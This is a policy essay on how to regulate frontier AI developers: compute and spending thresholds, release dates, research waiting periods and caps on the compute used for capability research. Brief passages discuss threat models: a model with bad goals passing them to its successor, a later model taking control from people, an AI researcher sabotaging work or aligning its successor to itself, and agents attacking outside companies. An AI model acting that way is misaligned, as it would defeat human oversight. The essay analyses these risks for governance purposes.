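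Scher and colleagues try to solve this by controlling the chips. Of the eight proposals, only theirs would move chips into monitored facilities, and it would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A cluster that size would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the proposal would start supervising training, and about five years to reach the level it would ban. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known chips even under a very low threshold, though at a higher cost, and could track new ones because so few factories make them. Inspectors would be most likely to fail at finding chips that owners hid before the agreement began.

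## Spending and revenue as thresholds

As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models cross any fixed compute threshold. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by adding a dollar threshold, which exempts small companies even if they do a large training run. California and New York use a company's revenue, the FRONTIER Act would use revenue together with AI spending, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used the cost of a single training run.

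### Four different amounts

| Test | What it stands for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | How capable the model is | Capability that comes from better methods, earlier experiments or a stronger teacher model |
| Total research spending | Whether the company can build frontier models | Small companies that copy what larger ones have discovered |
| Revenue | Whether the company can afford to comply | Well-funded developers that sell little or nothing |
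| Capital spending on data centres | How much computing power will soon exist | Developers that rent their chips |

A company can be large by one of these tests and small by another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Its revenue was around $3.7 billion, and it owned hardly any of the chips it used. A $1 billion threshold would have covered OpenAI if applied to research spending or revenue, but not if applied to a training run, and probably not if applied to capital spending.

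Revenue is a fairly good indicator of whether a company can pay for auditors and lawyers, but a poor one of how capable its models are. A developer that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York, however capable its models were. It would also be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers, which apply only to those that meet thresholds of both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending.

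Capital spending has the opposite problem, because most of it comes from companies that build data centres for many purposes. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, partly on leases and power contracts for future capacity. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A leading developer may also invest little itself. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) examines the document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and reports capital spending of just $482 million for the first half of 2026, about 3% of revenue.

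### Converting compute to dollars

The cost of a training run depends on how many hours the chips work and what each hour costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (useful operations per second x 3,600) x price per chip-hour

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general industry price for 2024, the run costs $139 million. At $1 an hour, it costs half that.

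At 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, so the compute threshold alone spared small developers. Critics of SB 1047 pointed out that this would not last, and legislators responded by adding the $100 million condition, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

A model had to meet both conditions, but the dollar condition made no difference at first because, at $2 per chip-hour, any training run of 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million. It would have begun to matter once the price fell below $1.44, the point at which the 69 million chip-hours needed for such a run cost $100 million. If the cost of compute falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, as one estimate suggests, the price would drop from $2 to $1.44 in about 15 months. After five years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $37 million, and a developer could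 use 2.7 x 10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million.

The dollar condition therefore keeps ordinary models out, but it also makes the rule more likely to miss dangerous ones. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, and cheaper chips increase the compute a developer can use without spending $100 million.

The two measures also diverge when developers change how they train. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining but much less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. The model in the earlier example, which used 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1.6 x 10^25 for reinforcement learning, costs $72 million at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation throughout. If utilisation drops to 10% during reinforcement learning, that stage costs $89 million and the total rises to $139 million, the same as the run of 10^26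 FLOP above. A dollar test therefore gives reinforcement learning more weight than a compute test does, which may be an advantage now that so much capability comes from it.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the cost of a training run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a regulator without access to the company's records could not confidently tell whether such a run cost more or less than, say, $400 million.

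### What counts as spending

A law that refers to "spending" has to define it as either cash paid or the expense in the company's accounts. Suppose one developer buys $4 billion of chips and uses them for four years, while another rents similar chips. On a cash basis, the first developer spends $4 billion in the first year and almost nothing afterwards. If it depreciates the chips, spreading their cost evenly over the four years, it records an expense of $1 billion each year. The second developer pays rent throughout. A threshold based on a single year's cash would cover the first developer only in the year it bought the chips, though its research had not changed. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would reduce this problem but not remove it.

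The length of the depreciation period can matter as much as the threshold itself. OpenAI reported $1 billion of research compute for 2024 after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and estimated the full cost at $2 billion. By the same reasoning, a three-year period would make it $3 billion.

Anthropic's accounts will soon be harder to compare from year to year, because the company is moving away from ordinary cloud rental. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a new arrangement in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, for $125.2 billion over five years. According to Tully, Anthropic will buy the chips itself in some cases. Its capital spending could therefore rise greatly without a matching change in its research. However, Epoch AI finds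 that institutional investors lend the money up front and that suppliers such as Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk, so much of the initial outlay may still appear in other companies' accounts.

A developer does not always pay its cloud supplier the market price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. Such a supplier might charge less because it also profits from its shares in the developer. If it charged $1 per chip-hour when the market price was $2, a developer whose research compute would cost $1.5 billion at the market price would pay $750 million and fall below a $1 billion threshold. Lawmakers could prevent this by valuing each chip-hour at a published market price, whatever the developer paid, but the regulator would then need to know how many hours the developer used.

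A threshold based on all research spending includes staff pay as well as compute. At the Chinese developer Z.ai, research compute made up about 59% of expenses in the first half of 2025 and staff about 23%, according to Epoch AI. If a company replaces researchers with AI agents, a measure that covers only compute changes only by the amount of compute the agents use. If share-based pay counts towards the threshold, a rising share price can push a company over it.

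Failed training runs are easier to account for in a company's total spending than in the cost of one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should count compute twice if a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether it should count compute used on a new technique that fails. A company's total research spending includes these costs, so no one has to assign them to a particular model.

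A company could split its research among subsidiaries, so the law has to count related companies together. It then has to separate their research from their other activities. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sit inside much larger companies that divide their chips among research, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips. The company itself would know, but it would have some freedom in allocating shared costs.

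Spending and revenue thresholds work worst for developers that governments support. A state laboratory may receive chips and electricity without paying for them, and may have no revenue. The thresholds are also harder to apply to foreign companies because of exchange rates and different accounting categories. Z.ai's figure for research compute, for example, includes fees to outside suppliers but not the cost of hardware it owns.

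Securities filings now make some of these figures public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The total doesn't measure research alone, because Anthropic also needs compute to serve customers. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the same filing, but $72.4 billion of its expenses came from revaluing financial instruments. The net loss is about nine times the compute and infrastructure expense, so a law that used the wrong line of the accounts could be wrong by that factor.

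Future commitments are even less clear. From the same filing, Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion of planned compute and infrastructure spending, Tully counts $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion. The totals presumably differ because they include different contracts. A developer that stays private does not have to publish these figures. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024, for example, come from documents that the company showed investors that September, before the year had ended.

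### How little goes to final training runs

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave Denain and Wu figures for the companies' spending on research compute. They estimated how much compute each company had used for its released models, converted it to dollars and compared it with that spending. They matched each year of spending with models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model before releasing it.

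| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the cost.

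MiniMax's figure is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the researchers could not also exclude the experiments behind those models. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ so much in size and business that the pattern they share seems likely to hold at other companies.

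If final runs take a tenth of research compute spending, a company that spends $100 million a year on them spends about $1 billion on research compute. SB 1047's $100 million threshold for a single run and a $1 billion threshold for a whole company would then cover companies of roughly the same size, as long as each did one large run a year. A company could avoid the first threshold, but not the second, by dividing the same budget among ten smaller runs.

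### Regulating the company

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on what they spend, with model-based rules playing a smaller part. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research into models that are trained on broad data and meant to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The dollar figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone.

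Part of their case is that a model-based test can miss a capable model. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, whereas a test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered the company whatever kind of model it built next.

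Such a test also avoids many disputes over how to count compute. One is whether a model trained below the threshold should count if its developer used a covered model to discover its design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they see no reason to make the whole law depend on the answers. Legislators with little technical knowledge can also keep track of frontier companies more easily than frontier models.

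Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic argument is that some risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build a powerful model of its own, or a malicious employee might sabotage the systems that monitor other models. A model without dangerous biological knowledge could work with a weaker one that has it. Regulators who examine each model separately could miss all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, which regulators approve one by one, change much less after they leave the factory.

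This argument is convincing for duties such as security, staff vetting and oversight of internal AI use. It is less convincing for deciding whose models the government should test, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Z.ai, for example, had total expenses of $312 million in the first half of 2025, a rate well under $1 billion a year, and revenue of only $27 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on an index of cyber capabilities, only six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai may have grown a lot since its 2025 accounts. If its research spending on compute tripled each year, it would pass $1 billion around the end of 2026.

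Followers can spend less than the leader because they do not have to repeat its experiments. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, but only MiniMax clearly fits that prediction. They mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Epoch AI has found that it takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach models that run on a personal computer.

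Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that regulators would have seen most of these capabilities at a large company first. Regulators would then have some months to prepare, which is useful against cyberattacks if software companies fix the vulnerabilities in their products in time. But this warning would not let regulators require a small developer to test a model before publishing its weights. A law needs another way to cover that developer, such as the European Commission's power to designate individual models.

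A spending threshold can also be slow to cover a large company. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when it was presumably already working on Claude 3, one of the frontier models that SB 1047's drafters had in mind as the generation to exceed. A $1 billion threshold would probably have missed Anthropic that year. The words "plans to spend" help because Anthropic's spending was growing fast enough to cross the threshold soon afterwards.

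The reverse error, covering a rich company that builds no frontier model, seems less serious. A carmaker might spend $2 billion on driving software, which falls outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, and then adapt the same models to household robots, which might fall within it. A company with that budget can afford to write a safety framework it turns out not to need. Revenue alone would be a much worse test because it would cover every large retailer. The state laws avoid this by also requiring a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

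Entity-based regulation can involve an industry body as well as a government agency. A proposal published by Lawfare would require all frontier developers to follow an industry body's rules. The rules would have the force of law, with a right of appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The proposal would still need a test of who counts as a frontier developer.

### Whether spending tracks the pace of progress

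Spending on AI is growing quickly by every measure, but the rates differ.

| What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14x |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8x |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Recent trend | 3x a year |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 17x, or about 4x a year |
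| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x a year |

Capital spending has grown more slowly than any of these. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 11% from the previous quarter, which would be about 50% a year if that rate continued.

Revenue is a regulator's weakest measure of pace, because it depends on rivals and customers as well as on the model. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. He attributes this partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to an impressive OpenAI model. Anthropic's compute spending rose roughly 75% in the same quarter, from $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion.

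Research spending should be a better guide, but capability has not risen as smoothly as spending has. Anthropic's compute spending grew about sixteenfold from 2023 to 2025, or fourfold a year, and kept growing at nearly that rate in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, its pretraining loss stalled for a while and then fell quickly. Capability scores kept rising during the stall, so the mismatch is smaller by that measure. Annual totals also hide changes in spending within a year. Still, nobody could have predicted from the spending when progress would be fast or slow.

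The cost of a single training run is an even worse measure of pace. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, though it was more capable and OpenAI's overall compute budget was rising.

Total compute spending can also exaggerate the growth of research. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, nearly three quarters of it on research and development. In 2025 it spent around $17 billion, but only about half of its compute went to research. On these rough figures, total spending grew 2.5-fold and research spending only 1.7-fold, because many more people were using its products. Total spending could also miss growth in research if a company moved chips from serving customers to research.

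Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If AI systems are taking over research work, this growth probably matters more for the pace of research than the threefold yearly growth in OpenAI's total compute spending.

A limit on spending would also slow progress less than proportionally. In Tadepalli's model, halving research compute while keeping the same researchers slows progress by about 27%. To halve the pace, a company would have to cut its research compute by a factor of nearly five. The estimate is rough, but diminishing returns to compute seem likely, since a company that had to cut experiments would drop the least promising first.

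Long contracts would make a spending cap expensive. Tully reports that Anthropic must pay for 70% of its contracted capacity, by value, even if the capacity goes unused. A cap that applied immediately would force the company to break those contracts or exceed the cap. If the cap applied only to research, Anthropic could keep the chips and use them to serve customers, but regulators would have to check what each chip was being used for.

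## Release dates and waiting periods

Most charts of AI progress plot models' scores against release dates because those dates are public, unlike most figures on compute and spending. In 2026, researchers and company leaders began to propose rules about timing, such as a minimum wait before a company may use a new model to help build its successor.

### Trends by release date

One of the best-known trends comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In a METR paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks and measured how often AI models completed the same tasks. They then calculated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model completes with 50% probability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning it had even odds of completing a task that takes an expert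 that long. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks. The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at about 197 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131, near the edge of the old estimate's uncertainty range. The choice of period matters a lot for extrapolation. Starting from 50 minutes, two years of progress leads to a horizon of about 11 hours at the slower rate and 40 hours at the faster one.

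Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original paper had also noted a possible acceleration that year, but from only six data points. The post treats the January revision as confirmation, and predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Progress at Anthropic, at least, had not slowed by the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

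Charts like METR's have few data points because only a handful of models set a new record each year, so one postponed release can noticeably change the slope. The tests are also running out of difficult tasks, and METR's January set already had relatively few that the latest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

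Release date works as a predictor because it stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, algorithms, data and, recently, help from AI itself. Forecasters can use it without confidential information from companies. But the trend doesn't separate these causes, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much capping one of them would slow progress. Release date also cannot identify dangerous models, since companies release small, weak models alongside their best ones.

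### What a release date leaves out

A developer may use a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to the first version of Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes site. Four months later, the public still did not have access. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had announced the model in the meantime but declined to release it, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

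The charts that Kaplan published in December give a rare view of this gap. They include released Claude models and three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The August model was by then three to four months old. 机器之心 points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. These are not necessarily delayed products, since some internal models may be experiments that the company never meant to sell.

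If every model is released with the same delay, a trend by release date still has the correct slope, but public models lag behind internal ones. With a four-month delay, the time horizons of public models are behind by a factor of 1.5 if horizons double every 197 days, and by a factor of 1.9 if they double every 131 days. The same delay therefore hides a larger gap when progress is fast, which is when regulators most need to know about it.

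A changing delay also distorts the slope. Suppose a developer finishes two models a year apart, and the second has eight times the time horizon of the first. The time horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. The developer releases the first model after one month and the second after four, perhaps because it now tests more carefully. The release dates are 15 months apart, so the time horizon appears to double every five months. Outsiders would mistake the longer delay for slower progress.

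METR's public chart of time horizons covers only public models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR had much better access to Anthropic when it assessed the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of that material, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

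Version names can mislead too. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2025 that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, he did not specify which one. The gap between training and release was about two to five months if he meant the first model, and six to nine if he meant the second. A new version number also doesn't always mean a new round of pretraining, since Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss.

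Some models have no single release date. A developer may give a model to its staff, then to selected partners, then to paying customers in some countries and finally to everyone. Dating models by first outside access gives a different trend from dating them by general availability, so a law that refers to "release" has to specify which stage counts.

### Announced schedules

An announced schedule is weaker evidence than a release date, because the company can change it. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often AI companies' schedules slip, but Anthropic gave a clear example in November. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along. It had also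 paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, and this delayed some launches.

Anthropic made these changes voluntarily, and no regulator could have stopped it from keeping the original dates. It could also bring a date forward if a competitor seemed about to overtake it. Companies may also announce optimistic dates to impress investors or keep customers from switching. A forecast of AI progress that relies on companies' plans will be affected by all of these decisions.

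Schedules could still help a regulator decide when to examine a developer. A law could require developers to file their planned training and release dates confidentially and to report any change. The planned start of pretraining would be more useful than the release date, because it comes before the company has a new model to use. A changed date would then give the regulator a reason to ask questions, and a company would gain little by hiding it.

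### Review before release

Some legal duties, such as California's transparency reports, are due when a developer releases a model. California also has a separate rule on internal use, without which the state would have had no right to a routine report on Mythos during the model's first four months inside Anthropic.

Governments can also delay or restrict a model's release. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists two American cases from 2026: export controls that delayed the release of Claude Fable, and restrictions on the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A blog post, *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, quotes a report that the Trump administration would approve customers case by case during a preview period. The Senate bill that Ted Cruz blocked would have made government access to models routine, starting at least 45 days before release.

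Delays of this kind are expensive. Dean Ball, who has also argued for regulating AI companies by their spending, points out that a model is at the frontier for only a few months after its release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins fall, so each week of delay cuts into the time a company has to recover its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasted six months and competitors kept to their own timetables, a 45-day review would use up a quarter of it. Ball also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that a government approves.

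*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different objection, that delaying release alone may make the world less safe. Companies use their models internally to help build the next ones, so a model with bad goals could pass them on. If a later model could take control from people, the best chance to intervene may have come months earlier, before the public saw either model. A review that delays only the release lets this internal work continue. Meanwhile, the rest of society has less time to understand what AI can do, outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and power is concentrated in fewer hands. The post tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

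The post concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says that an early release lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or distil it, which speeds up the whole field. The post calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of early release but guesses that the benefits are larger. That seems reasonable for a model that is very good at AI research and would do little harm in public hands. It is harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, where a few weeks of testing might be worth a wider gap between the company's models and the public's.

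### Waiting periods for AI research

A waiting period restricts a developer's internal use of a model, which a pre-release review does not. Amodei proposed one on 30 November 2026. He had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that developers should slow down. His reasons were that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

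The second essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law built on five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally
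- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block internal training as well as releases
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up

The waiting period in the law would be 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei says AI models cannot yet build their successors without people but may soon be able to, and he wants to keep the process from "accelerating out of control". Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

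Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times interprets the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign that the company is under pressure to keep up with its competitors.

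In August Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait. Their best guess is that companies should have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. They present this as a cap, which could rise over time, on the capability of the models that do the research. It would slow progress and also delay the point at which a model doing AI research is capable enough to sabotage the work or align its successor with itself. They would combine the wait with other rules but not with a limit on how companies divide their compute, because they think a government should choose one or the other.

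If Anthropic's November internal model finished training on 30 November, it could help with capability research from 14 December under the company's own rule. A 60-day wait would end on 29 January 2027 and a 90-day wait on 28 February. Under the nine-month rule, the company would have to wait until the end of August, and its researchers would only recently have been able to use the first version of Mythos.

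How much a waiting period slows progress depends mostly on how long it takes to build each generation of models. The table assumes that work on a new generation begins only when the previous one is allowed to help. It also shows how much shorter the newest permitted model's time horizon would be than the newest model's, if horizons double every 131 days.

| Waiting period | Reduction in time horizon | Generations a year if each takes six months to build | Generations a year if each takes two weeks to build |
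|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0 | 26 |
| 14 days | 7% | 1.9 | 13 |
| 60 days | 27% | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 90 days | 38% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Nine months | 77% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely matter at the slower speed but halve the number of generations at the faster one. A fixed wait therefore works as a speed limit should, with little effect until AI research becomes very fast. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. If that model is nearly as good, they may lose very little.

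*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the essay's early reception as chilly outside Anthropic. The September essay had done better, at least among other AI companies. Parekh reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. It is easier to agree that the industry should slow down than to accept a particular number of days. California's SB 27 also requires the largest companies to wait before using new models in AI research.

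### Release before internal research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring a company to make a model public before using it for its own AI research, without setting a fixed waiting period. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours the same order for models that can automate all or nearly all of that research. People outside the company would then know what the model could do before it began working on its successor. A company might object that internal use is how it learns whether a model is aligned. The post gives this objection some weight but favours testing the model first in work where less is at stake.

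Such a rule would have barred Anthropic from using Mythos for AI research for as long as it considered the model too dangerous to release. That would give a company a strong commercial reason to develop better safeguards, but also a reason to persuade itself that its existing ones were good enough.

The LessWrong essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a narrower rule, under which a company that uses a model internally would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, though not to the public. At the moment, a company with the best coding model can use it to catch up in other areas, such as scientific research. If rivals had the same model, that advantage would disappear, and the company would have less reason to automate AI research. Companies clearly value the advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff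 were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

The essay acknowledges that sharing would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind would start competing again. Regulators would also have to catch companies that gave rivals a weakened version or charged them an absurdly high price. Companies would still want to build excellent coding models, because customers pay for them.

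In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could (Willison reproduces the suggestion). Howard does not want to slow AI down and was describing what people who do should support. He says the frontier would by definition stop advancing, but it would still advance if a competitor used the top model to build a better one. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model for frontier research, and the former leader could use that model to build a better one still. The rule would do more to keep companies level than to slow them down.

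### Who pays, and what starts the clock

A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier falls mainly on the leading company. Amodei calls even Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that adopted a 90-day wait on its own could lose much of its lead, which is a good argument for putting the wait into law. Amodei also estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a nine-month wait that applied only in the United States might use up most of that lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers depend on copying, but less plausible once they can automate their own research.

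A research wait at least costs the company less than an equally long release delay, because the company can sell the model from the first day and keep the few profitable months that Ball worries about. The public also gets the model sooner relative to the company's own researchers.

It is difficult to define when the waiting period should start. Both Anthropic's rule and the nine-month version count from the end of training, but developers can keep training a model indefinitely. If every update restarted the waiting period, a company that updated its model weekly could never use it for research. But if updates did not restart it, a company could wait out the period with an early version and then improve the model as much as it liked. A better rule might apply to each saved version of the weights, so that researchers could use only versions at least 60 days old. This would also stop a company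 from using a nearly finished model before training officially ended.

The starting point of the waiting period also affects safety. Developers often do some safety training late, after a model has most of its capabilities. If this training restarted the waiting period, a company in a hurry would have a reason to skip it. Lawmakers could exempt updates that only make a model safer, but someone would have to check that each update did nothing else.

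Anthropic's exception for safety work raises a similar problem. A model that searches for flaws in a training program may also make the program faster, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful. The exception is still worthwhile, because without it the waiting period would hold back the safety work it is meant to allow time for. But it would be hard for outsiders to check that a company stays within the exception. Lifland and colleagues say auditors would need to be able to tell when a company is using AI to automate AI research, and the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could check for this. If a new model writes training examples for its successor during the waiting period, the evaluators should count that as helping to build the successor.

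Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier. A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements, each too small to count as an advance. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one the company had 90 days earlier, but that would require a capability score the company could not easily manipulate.

Patel's rule avoids most disputes about timing, since a public release is easy to verify. But the company can end the wait by releasing the model, and in a close race it might do so before the safeguards were ready. Requiring an independent test before release, as Amodei proposes, would remove that option. The testers would then decide when both sales and research could start, so they would need enough staff to work quickly and enough independence to refuse approval.

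## Limits on the share of compute used for AI research

A waiting period controls which models a company may use for AI research, but not how much research it does. During the wait, researchers can run as many experiments with the previous model as their chips allow. In late 2026 several researchers and a California senator proposed also capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable.

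Thresholds in current law are based on the total operations in a single training run. Final training runs use only a small part of research compute, so a limit on single runs would miss most research. The new proposals instead cover everything a company's chips do, including failed runs, small experiments and AI agents that write code for researchers. Regulators would have to classify each operation by its purpose rather than by the model it belongs to.

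### From chip logs to a published percentage

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed plan. Dean and Larsen published it quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, who started the job and when it ran. When a model answers questions, the log would also show which model it was and how much text it processed. The company would keep the transcript too, unless an agreement with the customer forbids it. Each job's entry would link to any other jobs that job started. Without those links, if a researcher asked an AI agent for help and the agent launched 50 experiments, nobody could trace the experiments back to the research project.

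The company would then convert its different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. Suppose it owns 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that are 2.5 times as fast, and does all its research on 40,000 of the new ones. Research occupies 20% of the chips but uses 29% of the computing power. If the company counted chips without weighting them by speed, it could lower its reported share just by moving research to its fastest chips.

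The next step is to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Capability research includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. AI would do part of the sorting and people the rest.

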